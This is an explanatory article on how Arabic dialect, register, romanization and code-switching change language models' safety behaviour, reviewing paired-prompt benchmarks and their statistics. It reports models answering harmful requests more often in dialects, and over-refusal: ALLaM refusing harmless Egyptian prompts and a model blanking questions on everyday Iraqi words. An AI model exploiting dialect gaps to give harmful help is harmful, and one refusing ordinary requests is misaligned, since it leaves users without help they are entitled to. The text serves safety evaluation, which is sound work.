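# How AI Safety Behaviour Varies with Dialect, Register and Script within One Language

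## Varieties within a language and how safety is measured

A large language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers train these models to help with most requests but decline some, such as requests for help in hurting or defrauding people. A model's safety behaviour is which requests it declines, which it answers only in part, and how much usable detail it gives when it answers.

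Developers and researchers mostly build and test safety behaviour using standard written language. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a safety test for Arabic and reviews earlier tests, most of which were in English. The earlier Arabic tests used only formal standard Arabic, did not label the variety of Arabic, or did not test the same request in several varieties.

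Ordinary users type in the dialect they speak at home, in slang, in the letters of another language, or in two languages at once. Linguists call any recognisable form of a language a variety, including the standard form. The question is whether a model behaves the same way when it receives the same request in a different variety.

### One sentence, four kinds of change

A dialect is the form of a language spoken in a region or by a social group, with its own words and grammar. Register is the level of formality or style, including slang, that a speaker chooses for a situation. Script is the set of letters used to write a language. Code-switching, which some papers call code-mixing, is using two or more languages or varieties in one message. Any of the four can change while the request stays the same.

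Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank*, annotated the grammar of the same 1,000 travel sentences in the dialects of Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis, and set them beside Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written Arabic shared across Arab countries. One of the sentences asks which bus goes to the city centre. In the Beirut rows below, the words for "bus" and "goes" come from the treebank, and the rest of the wording is illustrative. The accented letters are for readers of English. Except in the script row, a Lebanese writer would type the Arabic words in Arabic letters.

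| What changes | "Which bus goes to the city centre?" |
|---|---|
| Nothing (MSA) | *ayy ḥāfila tadhhab ilā wasaṭ al-madīna?* |
| Dialect (Beirut) | *ayya bāṣ birūḥ ʿa wasaṭ el-madīne?* |
| Register (Beirut, more polite) | *law samaḥt, ayya bāṣ birūḥ ʿa wasaṭ el-madīne?* |
| Script (Beirut, Latin letters and digits) | *ayya bas birou7 3a wasat el madine?* |
| Code-switching (Beirut with English) | *ayya bus birūḥ ʿal city centre?* |

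Dialects differ in sentence structure as well as vocabulary. In the MSA version of the sentence, the bus "goes to" a place. In the Cairo version it "takes" a passenger, and the Doha version has no preposition. Some differences can mislead a reader from another region. The written verb *nktb* means "I write" in Tunis and Rabat but "we write" in Beirut, Cairo, Doha and MSA.

Code-switching also varies in where the switch occurs. Hamed, Sabty and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Code-switched Arabic NLP*, distinguish a switch between sentences, a tag such as "okay" added to an Arabic sentence, a switch partway through a sentence, and a switch inside a single word, as when an Egyptian speaker puts an Arabic prefix on the English verb "evaluate".

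In real messages, the four kinds of change tend to occur together. People who write Arabic in Latin letters are usually writing dialect, and they often mix in English or French. If a test compares MSA in Arabic letters with dialect in Latin letters, both the variety and the script change, so a difference in the model's behaviour could come from either.

### Diglossia, and where Arabizi came from

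Diglossia is a community's use of two forms of one language, a formal one for writing and ceremony and an everyday one for conversation. Arabic is a textbook example. Children grow up speaking their regional dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) at school, so MSA has no native speakers, although newspapers, officials and teachers across the Arab world use it.

Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and the Arabic dialects differ much more than a legal letter and a text message do in English. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), which looks back over twenty years of work on Arabic language technology, says one of the field's early mistakes was assuming that tools built for MSA would work for the dialects with some adaptation. It argues that the dialects are distinct varieties, not informal MSA, and that each needs its own resources.

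Abo Mokh and colleagues' measurements mostly fit that view. The overall mix of grammatical constructions is nearly the same across varieties, with similarity scores between 93% and 98% for every pair. Vocabulary differs much more. In the larger collection from which the sentences come, lexical similarity between two varieties averages only 25.8%. When the team trained a parser, a program that labels the grammatical relations in a sentence, on MSA alone, it scored 83.2% on MSA and 67.4% on the five dialects. This result concerns parsing, not safety, but it gives some idea of how much a system's performance can drop between two forms of what people call one language.

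Romanization, which means writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script, is a further source of variation. Informal romanized Arabic is called Arabizi, or Arabic chatspeak. It arose because early mobile phones, and even early smartphones, did not properly support Arabic script. Writers spelled words by ear and used digits for sounds that English and French lack, such as 3 for the letter ʿayn and 7 for a breathy *h*.

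People still write Arabic in Latin letters, although phones have long supported Arabic script. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers in 2025. Among the 91 who explained their views, 13 mentioned that romanized Arabic is faster to type, 11 that it saves them from changing keyboards when they mix languages, and 8 that some readers, for example in the diaspora, cannot read Arabic script. Use seems to be falling, most clearly in Egypt, though the sample is small and leans towards researchers and students. Romanized Arabic has no spelling rules, and an earlier study cited in the paper found 69 spellings of "God willing" in a collection of Algerian comments.

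### How a chat model acquires refusals

A model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This teaches it languages and facts, but not to refuse requests reliably. It learns to refuse in later training.

The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests, write or generate the reply they want for each, and train the model to make each word of that reply more probable. If the collection pairs harmful requests with refusals, the model also learns to refuse. A small share of refusals can be enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples, and the resulting model gave safe replies to roughly 95% of harmful prompts. The refusals are also fairly uniform. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 items from a widely used training set and found that most of those containing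 a refusal opened with it and then gave a reason.

Developers can also use other methods, alone or on top of this one. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares plain fine-tuning with two of them. One trains the model on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision. The other, preference optimisation, trains the model to favour the better of two replies to the same request.

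In reinforcement learning the model produces its own replies and a scoring system rewards them. OpenAI's recent recipe shows what such a score can look like. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each reply a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and use the product as the reward:

*r = h × s*

A detailed answer that clearly breaks the rules has *s* = 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness, so it gets little reward. A refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative can get much more, because helpfulness here includes useful redirection. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

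A test that looks only for refusals such as "I can't help with that" will miss a growing share of safe behaviour. A separate empirical question is whether the behaviour a model learns from examples in the standard form of a language carries over to other varieties.

### What the studies count

A model usually responds to a harmful request in one of three ways. It refuses explicitly, redirects safely, or gives a harmful answer with detail that would help someone do damage. A safe redirection might discourage the act, point the user to help, or give only general information that nobody could misuse. Abdelnasser and colleagues add a middle label, "controversial", for replies whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why.

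These labels give two rates. The refusal rate is the share of replies that are refusals. The unsafe response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of replies that give a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. One rate can be far from 100% minus the other, as the counts in *SalamahBench* show. The paper put 49,620 harmful prompts, in MSA and five dialects, to three models built for Arabic. A safeguard classifier (a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe) gave each reply a safety label and separately marked whether it was a refusal. The percentages below come from those counts.

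| Model | Refusals | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 2 | 68.8% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Karnak 1 | 58.1% | 80.2% | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| ALLaM 2 | 80.0% | 95.6% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

Fanar 2 replied to 31.2% of the prompts without refusing, but only 4.2% of all its replies were unsafe, or 9.2% including the controversial ones. At least 10,925 of its replies were safe without being refusals. Of these three models, the one that refused most had the fewest unsafe replies, but this pattern need not hold when comparing two varieties. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts in MSA, redirects 15 and answers 5 harmfully, while in dialect it refuses 60, redirects 35 and answers 5 harmfully. Its refusal rate is 20 points lower in dialect, but it gives the same number of harmful answers. Abdelnasser and colleagues treat the refusal rate as descriptive for this sort of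 reason, and warn that a high one "does not by itself indicate strong alignment".

A high refusal rate can also be a fault, because the model may be declining harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *SalamahBench* cannot detect this because it contains only harmful prompts, and detecting it requires harmless requests on similar subjects. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. The self-harm category, for example, has 1,395 safe entries and 2,495 unsafe ones.

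The last outcome, a comprehension failure, is a response that is harmless only because the model did not understand the request. In Arabizi, for example, *matar* can mean "airport" or "rain", so a model asked the way to the airport might reply about the weather. If the misread request had been harmful, the reply would most likely be labelled safe, because none of the four labels in *SalamahBench* covers comprehension failures. A model that understands a dialect poorly can therefore look safer in it than in the standard form, and this apparent safety would disappear as its understanding improved.

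### When a shift counts as a fault

Under a sensible standard, whether the model helps and the substance of its answer should depend on the request, while tone, language and local facts may vary with the user. Someone who writes in Tunisian Arabic, for example, may well want an answer in Tunisian Arabic, in an easy tone, with Tunisian prices. It is a fault if the model's willingness to help or the substance of its answer shifts when only the variety has changed. If the model gives harmful answers more often in a dialect, that dialect's speakers and those around them are less protected, and if it over-refuses more often, those speakers have a less useful tool.

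Slang can change how serious a request sounds. English speakers who write "I'm dead" under a joke mean that they laughed, and a model that responds with a crisis line has misread them. Mistaking real distress for a joke is worse, and it can happen because people in distress sometimes write about it flippantly. So a slang version and a standard version with the same dictionary meaning may be different requests. Speakers of the variety can settle whether they are. If they read both versions as asking for the same thing with the same intent, a change in the model's decision is a fault. If they read one as a joke and the other as a plan, the model's behaviour ought to change.

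Wording can change whether a model answers a request even when no dialect or slang is involved. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's earlier o3 model receiving the same technical question in two standard English phrasings, answering one in full and refusing the other. They attribute this to training that centres on the intent a prompt implies, and they propose judging the safety of the output instead. Their policy still has the model decline when a user explicitly states a wish to do harm, even if the information itself would be allowed. This fits the standard reasonably well, because a stated intention is part of the request in a way that rough phrasing is not.

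A dialect is a harder case when it reveals the user's country, which spelling alone can do. Keleg and colleagues asked ten people from five countries to judge Arabizi versions of sentences chosen to contain no country-specific words. Most recognised over 90% of the versions written by people from their own country, though the Tunisian and Algerian judges hesitated more. For example, Lebanese writers usually spell the word for "old" as *adim*, while Tunisian writers usually spell it *9dim*.

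When a user asks how much notice a landlord must give, a reply based on the law of the user's country is better, but dialect is weak evidence of where someone lives. Many speakers of Lebanese Arabic live in Paris, and many sentences are acceptable in several dialects. A careful assistant would name the country it assumes or ask where the user lives.

An act can be legal in one country and a crime in another. Zaghouani and colleagues caution that definitions of harm vary between cultural and legal settings, and that their own labels need checking before anyone uses them elsewhere. An answer may reasonably mention the local law, but whether the law should also change the decision to help is a policy dispute. A tester can separate that dispute from the effect of dialect by adding a third prompt, in MSA, that states the user's country. If the model treats an MSA user who mentions living in Morocco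 the same way as a user who writes Moroccan Arabic, it is responding to the country. If its decision changes only for the dialect user, it is responding to the dialect.

### Why a dialect is a different test from a foreign language

Earlier research found that models which refuse harmful prompts in English may answer them in other languages. A dialect differs from a separate language in two ways that affect what a test can show.

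Speakers often move between forms of their own language. Arabic speakers shift towards Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) when the setting is formal or the listener comes from another region, and Hamed and colleagues treat switching between MSA and dialect as a type of code-switching. One set of guidelines they describe uses a five-step scale from perfect MSA to pure dialect. While a safety gap between English and Arabic mostly separates groups of users, a gap between MSA and Egyptian Arabic can appear within a single conversation, such as when a user writes the first message carefully in MSA and the second hurriedly in dialect.

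The forms also share vocabulary, which makes them hard to tell apart. In shared tasks on labelling the language of each word in mixed text, MSA with dialect was the hardest pair, harder than Spanish with English or Hindi with English. A developer who wanted to detect dialect and then apply a special safeguard would depend on this difficult step. The overlap also affects the tests. Zaghouani and colleagues found that many harmful expressions are the same or nearly the same in MSA and the dialects. According to the translation guidelines for *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), a test of general knowledge in Arabic dialects, a short sentence put into dialect may look very similar to the MSA version. Paired prompts, which make the same request in two or more varieties, are the natural way to isolate the effect of wording. But when the prompts are short, a finding of no difference may mean only that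 the model received almost the same text twice.

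## Paired-prompt tests of standard and regional Arabic

The September 2026 version of *SalamahBench* contains 8,270 harmful requests, each written in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and in the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan dialects, for a total of 49,620 prompts. A tester can therefore count how often a model handles the MSA version of a request safely and a dialect version unsafely, or the reverse.

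### From nine datasets to six varieties

Abdelnasser and colleagues took their prompts from nine existing safety datasets, some in English and some already in Arabic. Few of these prompts were about defamation, so the team added 100. GPT-5.6 drafted them with placeholders, and people then completed and edited them.

To put every prompt into MSA first, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash translated the English prompts and any Arabic prompts that were in dialect or had no dialect label. It then compared each draft with the source and wrote a corrected version. One of the nine datasets, AraSafe, consists of prompts that Arabic speakers typed themselves in a range of varieties. Those prompts were translated from the speaker's own dialect into MSA and then into machine-written dialect, which the pairing requires but which loses the original wording.

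Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, separately judged whether each MSA prompt was harmful, and a person settled their disagreements. Human reviewers also checked that each prompt could draw a harmful reply and was in the right category. Two experts labelled a random 500 of the 10,754 candidates and agreed on harmfulness for 94.4% of them. A single expert judged each of the other candidates. The categories come from a standard hazard list by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The team left out the category for bad professional advice because a disclaimer can make such advice acceptable and classifiers cannot judge disclaimers reliably. Eleven named categories remain, plus a mixed group called Others.

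Gemini then translated each MSA prompt into the five dialects, again with a draft and a revision. Translation models sometimes refuse to translate harmful requests, and dropping those prompts would have made the benchmark milder. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, therefore checked whether each output was a translation or a refusal. After a refusal, Gemini tried up to two more times, and if that failed, Gemma translated the prompt. Gemma found 157 refusals at the first attempt, and all but two of these cases ended in a translation.

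Native speakers have audited only 120 of the 41,350 dialect prompts, all Egyptian and ten from each category. On a five-point scale, the translations averaged 4.98 for keeping the harmful intent and 4.73 for sounding natural. The lowest score, 4.59, was for using real Egyptian rather than mostly MSA with a few dialect words. For the other four dialects, the evidence is an automatic comparison of prompting methods, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the chosen method's translations at about 99 out of 100. This is a weak check because Gemini 3.1 Pro is from the same model family as the translator. An audit of the other dialects is under way, and it matters most for Moroccan, where some of the largest effects appear.

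### Dialect Shift and its category measure

The team gave each prompt to a model once, with randomness in the output turned off, and a safeguard classifier labelled the reply. The dialect comparisons use the strict unsafe response rate, which counts "controversial" replies as well as unsafe ones. The classifier matched human labels on 84.7% of a sample of 1,440 replies. Of those replies, 1,418 were in MSA, whatever the variety of the prompt. This helps the comparison because the classifier was labelling nearly the same kind of Arabic for standard and dialect prompts.

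Write *U(c, d)* for a model's unsafe response rate on harm category *c* in dialect *d*. The change from MSA is

*Δ(c, d) = U(c, d) − U(c, MSA)*

Dialect Shift (DS) is the plain average of these changes over the eleven named categories:

*DS(d) = [Δ(1, d) + Δ(2, d) + … + Δ(11, d)] / 11*

A positive Dialect Shift means that the model gives more harmful answers in the dialect. The average gives each category equal weight, so the 106 prompts on child sexual exploitation count as much as the 1,046 on hate. This keeps large categories from dominating the result, but it also means that a few dozen replies in a small category can change the overall average. Dialect Shift excludes the Others group, which has 3,503 prompts, or 42% of the benchmark.

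One average can hide categories that move in opposite directions. Category-Specific Dialect Deviation (CSDD) measures how far one category departs from the model's overall shift:

*CSDD(c, d) = Δ(c, d) − DS(d)*

The Saudi model ALLaM 2 has an unsafe response rate of 22.9% in MSA and 40.4% in Moroccan Arabic for intellectual property, which covers requests for copyrighted or confidential material. The model's Dialect Shift for Moroccan is +0.9 points. Subtracting this from the 17.5-point rise leaves a CSDD of +16.6 points, so nearly all of the rise is specific to this category.

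CSDD is a relative measure, so it is best read alongside the actual rates. ALLaM's CSDD for hate in Syrian is +0.6, even though its unsafe response rate for that category fell slightly, from 3.3% to 3.0%. The CSDD is positive only because the rates in the model's other categories fell by more on average.

### Testing a difference with discordant prompts

The intellectual property category has 166 prompts. ALLaM replied unsafely to 38 of them in MSA and 67 in Moroccan. It replied unsafely in both varieties to 25 prompts and in neither to 86. These 111 prompts do not show which variety is riskier. The other 55 are discordant, meaning that the model was safe in one variety and unsafe in the other. ALLaM replied unsafely to the Moroccan version of 42 of these and to the MSA version of 13.

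Abdelnasser and colleagues use the exact McNemar test, which counts only discordant prompts. If the variety made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 42 to 13 would occur by chance about once in 9,000 tries. The test also works when prompts vary widely in difficulty, because it compares each prompt only with its counterpart in the other variety.

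With few discordant prompts, even a perfect split proves little. When all *n* of them fall the same way, the probability of a split that extreme, counting both directions, is

*p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ*

When five prompts in a category are discordant, meaning that their standard and regional versions produce different outcomes, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With six, it is 0.031. A category with fewer than six discordant prompts therefore cannot give a significant result, so the team marks those cells and does not interpret them.

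ALLaM's unsafe response rate on suicide and self-harm prompts doubles from 3.6% in standard Arabic to 7.3% in Syrian. The increase comes from only four prompts, all of which drew a safe reply in standard Arabic and an unsafe one in Syrian, and it is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.125).

Three models, eleven categories and five dialects make 165 tests, so at a threshold of 0.05 about eight would come out significant even if dialect had no effect. The team therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false positives among the reported findings. This raises the minimum number of discordant prompts needed for a significant result from six to at least eight. For ALLaM, that rules out a significant result in any dialect for defamation, sex-related crimes, and suicide and self-harm, so the lack of one in these categories is not evidence that the model treats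 the varieties alike.

### Results for four models

A full run requires 49,620 replies and about 149,000 classifier judgements per model, so the team ran only four models in all six varieties. Three are built for Arabic: ALLaM 2 (7 billion parameters), Fanar 2 (27 billion) and Karnak 1 (41 billion). The table gives each model's category-averaged unsafe response rate in MSA and its Dialect Shift in percentage points. Shifts in bold remain significant after correction.

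| Model | MSA rate | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | **−1.3** | +0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 | **−1.6** | −0.8 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | **+1.5** | +1.1 | +1.3 | **+2.2** | +1.5 | **+1.5** |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | **+2.6** | **+4.4** | **+4.2** | **+5.1** | **+3.3** | **+3.9** |

Karnak is clearly less safe in every dialect than in MSA. Fanar is slightly less safe in dialect on average, by 0.4 to 2.6 points (95% confidence interval). ALLaM's mean shift of −0.8 has an interval from −1.7 to +0.1, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

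The differences between models are much larger than the differences between varieties. Karnak's unsafe response rate in MSA, its safest variety, is more than twice ALLaM's rate in Moroccan, its worst. Testing in MSA alone would be enough to identify the safest of these three models, but it would not show that Karnak's rate rises by almost a fifth in the varieties people actually speak.

The fourth model, Alibaba's general multilingual Qwen 3.8 27B, starts from a much lower category-averaged rate of 1.3% in MSA. The rate rises to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects, and all five increases, from 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points, are significant. These increases are about the same as Karnak's in percentage points but far larger as ratios, since the rate at least doubles in every dialect.

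When every prompt counts equally and the Others group is included, Qwen's increase is smaller, from 1.4% in MSA to between 2.5% and 3.6% in the dialects. The result also depends on the classifier. With Llama Guard 4, the rate still rises in every dialect, from 0.3% in MSA to as much as 3.0% in Moroccan. With a third classifier, PolyGuard, it falls in Moroccan, from 1.0% to 0.5%. PolyGuard missed most of the replies that people had labelled unsafe, so its result is weak evidence against an increase, but the exact size of Qwen's shift is less certain than its direction.

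### The categories behind the averages

A little algebra on the definitions tells how much one category contributes. If a tester drops category *c* and averages the remaining ten, the new shift is

*DS(d) − CSDD(c, d) / 10*

Removing the intellectual property category changes ALLaM's result for Moroccan Arabic from +0.9 to about −0.8. This is the only one of the fifteen combinations of Arabic model and dialect in which removing a single category reverses the sign.

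ALLaM's average change in unsafe response rate between MSA and dialect is near zero because two large changes offset each other. On intellectual property, its unsafe response rate rises in all five dialects, by 9.8 points on average. On indiscriminate weapons, which covers chemical, biological and similar weapons, the rate falls from 19.5% in MSA to an average of 11.4% in the dialects. Excluding the weapons category leaves the mean shift at about zero, while excluding intellectual property brings it to about −1.8 points, making ALLaM look somewhat safer in dialect than in MSA. ALLaM's apparent stability across dialects therefore depends on these two categories offsetting each other, which might not happen with a different set of prompts.

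Excluding intellectual property prompts also lowers Fanar's mean shift, from +1.5 to about +1.1 points. The remaining shift is spread thinly over several categories. Fanar's rise is significant only in Saudi Arabic, where responses to 34 prompts became unsafe and responses to 14 became safe.

Karnak's shift is broader and more worrying. Its rate of unsafe replies rises most on weapons prompts, from 42.9% in MSA to 59.3% in Lebanese, and rises about as much on average for defamation. Excluding both categories leaves a mean shift of about +2.5 points. The rate also rises for privacy in all five dialects, for nonviolent crimes significantly in four, and for violent crimes in three. Karnak's low Dialect Shift on intellectual property is not a sign of safety, because the unsafe rate is high everywhere, at 62.7% in MSA and between 59.6% and 63.9% in the dialects.

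Qwen 3.8 shows the sharpest rise in unsafe replies of any model on intellectual property. It replied unsafely to 5 of the 166 prompts in MSA (3.0%) and to between 29 and 55 in the dialects (17.5% to 33.1%). The category's CSDD averages +19.2 points, which contributes about 1.9 points to the model's mean shift, between half and three quarters of the total. Without this category, the rise is roughly 0.6 to 2.2 points. Some of that comes from defamation, where the unsafe rate rises from 1.7% in MSA to 12.1% in Moroccan. The rate for privacy stays below 1% throughout.

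A low rate of unsafe replies in MSA does not guarantee a low rate in the dialects. Qwen 3.8 was very good at refusing intellectual property prompts in MSA, but its unsafe rate rose more in dialect than any other model's. This result counts against the idea that refusals fail first where training made them weakest. Intellectual property is still a plausible weak spot, because models from several developers do badly on it even in MSA. Jais 2 and the earlier Fanar 1, which the team tested only in MSA, gave unsafe replies to 69.3% and 54.8% of those prompts.

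How much this matters depends on the type of harm. Dialect Shift gives equal weight to a reply that helps someone copy a book and one that helps build a weapon, though the second is more harmful. Dialect has no consistent effect on how the three Arabic models handle weapons requests. ALLaM improves in dialect, Karnak gets much worse, and Fanar barely changes.

### Other explanations for a shift

A dialect prompt differs from its MSA counterpart in wording as well as variety, and rewording a prompt can change a model's decision even within one variety. The number of pairs with different outcomes suggests a good deal of this instability. On nonviolent crimes, Fanar gave an unsafe reply only in Egyptian for 56 of 857 prompts and only in MSA for 42. The outcome therefore changed on 98 prompts, although the overall unsafe rate was only 1.6 points higher in Egyptian.

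Random flips of this kind cancel out in a paired test, but a consistent side effect of the translation would not. If Gemini's two-step process tends to produce blunter or clearer requests than the MSA originals, that could explain some of the shift. *SalamahBench* does not control for this with a second MSA wording of each prompt, made by the same process. The high marks for keeping the intent make a large effect of this kind unlikely in Egyptian, but the question remains open for the other dialects.

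A model's unsafe response rate may fall in dialect because it fails to understand some prompts. ALLaM 2 gave far fewer unsafe replies about weapons in Egyptian than in MSA, with 34 replies changing from unsafe to safe and 6 from safe to unsafe. Either its refusals work better in Egyptian or it understood the requests less well. In *DialectalArabicMMLU*, nineteen open-weight models answered general-knowledge questions substantially less accurately in dialects than in MSA, so some loss of understanding is likely in a model as small as ALLaM 2.

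Misunderstanding could also be hard to spot. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) tested a larger model of the same name through its chat application and found that its replies stayed fluent across dialects even where accuracy suffered, with Moroccan the weakest. To check, a speaker of the dialect would have to read the replies that changed and record whether the model had understood the prompt.

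### A smaller test with harmless prompts

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) describes a smaller test that, unlike *SalamahBench*, can measure over-refusal. It uses the same 730 prompts in several forms of Arabic, including MSA, Egyptian and Levantine, the dialect group of Syria, Lebanon and their neighbours. Of these, 210 are harmful and 520 are harmless, and about half of the harmless ones touch on sensitive subjects. The dialect versions are again machine translations. Two annotators checked 30 prompts in each dialect and found 27 natural or mostly natural, and one or two with a changed or invalid meaning.

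The outcome is refusal, as labelled by a classifier. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused before the team trained it further.

| Model | Harmful, MSA | Harmful, Egyptian | Harmful, Levantine | Harmless, MSA | Harmless, Egyptian | Harmless, Levantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.8 | 31.3 | 17.1 |
| Fanar 1 9B | 93.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
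| Llama 3 8B | 94.3 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 16.0 | 24.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.2 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.6 | 73.8 | 77.1 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

ALLaM looks perfectly stable on harmful prompts, much as the newer ALLaM 2 looks fairly stable in Abdelnasser and colleagues' averages. On harmless prompts, however, its refusals nearly triple, from about 56 of 520 in standard Arabic to about 163, or almost a third, in Egyptian. It is unknown whether ALLaM 2 has the same problem. This is worth testing because a general reluctance to answer in dialect could also produce the drop in unsafe replies about weapons.

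The other four models refuse fewer harmful prompts in both dialects. For the two Qwen models, the drop in Egyptian is about 15 points, which is too large to be sampling error. Fanar refuses 11 fewer prompts out of 210, a drop of 5 points, and Zbib and colleagues report no paired test to show whether this is more than noise. All five are small models from 2024 and 2025, well behind current ones.

Annotators read 44 replies, across several forms of Arabic, in which a model had not effectively refused a harmful prompt. They judged 25 of the replies harmful. Nine others mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user safely. The drop in refusals on this test therefore probably means more harmful answers in dialect, though fewer than the raw figures suggest.

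Llama 3 refuses fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic. If it were only more cautious or more lenient in Egyptian, both refusal rates would rise or both would fall. It seems instead to be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Egyptian.

### Natively written prompts without a comparison

For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani and colleagues recruited two annotators for each of seven kinds of harm, organised them into regional teams and had them write prompts as real people might phrase them, instead of translating them. In six weeks the teams wrote 24,051 prompts. Nearly half (11,619) are in MSA, and the rest are in Syrian (5,190), Moroccan (2,393), Egyptian (2,264), Palestinian (1,601) and Algerian (984) Arabic. Teammates checked each other's prompts and, before any discussion, agreed closely on whether a prompt was safe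 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Most of the paper is about training classifiers to recognise harmful prompts, but one experiment tests how chat models respond. The team drew 500 prompts, spread over the varieties and kinds of harm, sent them to seven models and had GPT-5.2 judge the replies. The unsafe response rates were low:

| Model | Unsafe replies out of 500 | Rate |
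|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fanar 2 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 0.2% |

Human readers found that the judge tended to miss unsafe replies, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. The team takes the results as a sign that current models generally handle harmful requests in dialect well, which is fair as a statement about the overall level of harm.

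The results don't show whether the models treat dialects alike. The paper gives one rate per model for all 500 prompts, some of which are in MSA, and doesn't break it down by dialect or compare dialects with MSA. If the sample has the same mix as the test set it came from, about 240 prompts are in MSA and 260 in the five dialects. GPT-4o-mini gave 23 unsafe replies, the published 4.6%. These could be 11 in MSA and 12 in dialect, which is 4.6% in each, or 1 in MSA and 22 in dialect, which is 0.4% and 8.5%.

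A model with almost no unsafe replies leaves less room for a gap, but the sample would still reveal very little about the smaller dialects. It would contain only about 20 Algerian prompts, and a model that gave harmful answers to one Algerian prompt in ten would have about a 12% chance of answering all 20 safely.

Publishing the split would only partly help, because the prompts in each variety differ in subject as well as wording. Adult content makes up about half of the harmful Egyptian prompts and none of the harmful Moroccan ones. If a model did worse in Egyptian than in Moroccan, the cause could be the dialect or the subject. The writers tried to keep the same intent across MSA and dialect where they could, but the dataset records only the kind of harm, the dialect and the safety label, and doesn't link prompts to their counterparts. Adding those links where counterparts exist would turn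 part of *ArabicDialectSafety* into a paired test in natural dialect, which neither translated benchmark can offer.

Unsafe response rates from different tests are also hard to compare. Fanar 2 has a rate of 1.0% here and 4.2% on *SalamahBench*, even when controversial replies are excluded. The gap is not evidence about dialect, because the tests use different prompts and judges.

Other recent evaluations have the same limitation. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred model, measures refusals on the 1,254 harmful prompts in AraSafe, which native speakers wrote in MSA and several dialects. It gives one rate per model for the whole set. Testing dialect as well as MSA is better than testing MSA alone, but a single average cannot show whether refusal rates differ between varieties.

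### Refusals of everyday Iraqi words

The clearest case of dialect triggering a refusal comes from *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic and Iraqi public life that was not designed to test for refusals. *Mizan* tested 27 models on language, local knowledge and official documents. One model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, returned nothing on seven questions about the meaning of ordinary Iraqi words, such as *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good") and *jahhal* ("children").

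Anthropic's service reported each blank as a refusal under its rules on cyber content, though the blanks had looked like technical faults at first. The same seven questions came back blank in three separate runs, and connecting directly to the service instead of through the team's intermediary gave the same result. The other 26 models refused nothing, including two from the same family without Fable 5's extra safety measures. Fable 5 answered nearly all of the remaining Iraqi comprehension questions correctly, so it could handle the dialect. The refusals probably came from an added safety filter that was trained on little Iraqi Arabic and misclassified common words as suspicious.

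Six of the seven refused questions were among the 50 on Iraqi comprehension, an over-refusal rate of 12% in that group. Fable 5 refused none of the MSA questions. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the MSA questions are different and only 20 of them test comprehension. A model with a true refusal rate of 12% in MSA would still answer all 20 about 8% of the time. No reading of a cyber policy covers a question about the word for "good", so these refusals are faults whatever the model does in MSA. However, these results don't show how common such faults are, in Iraqi or in any other dialect. *Mizan* also includes 50 questions on safety in an Iraqi setting, including genuinely harmful requests, but human judges have not yet scored the replies.

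## Tests of romanized and mixed-language writing

Dialect written in Arabic letters shares many words with Modern Standard Arabic. Romanization changes every letter, so even a model that reads Arabic well is more likely to misunderstand romanized dialect.

### The 2024 Arabizi experiment

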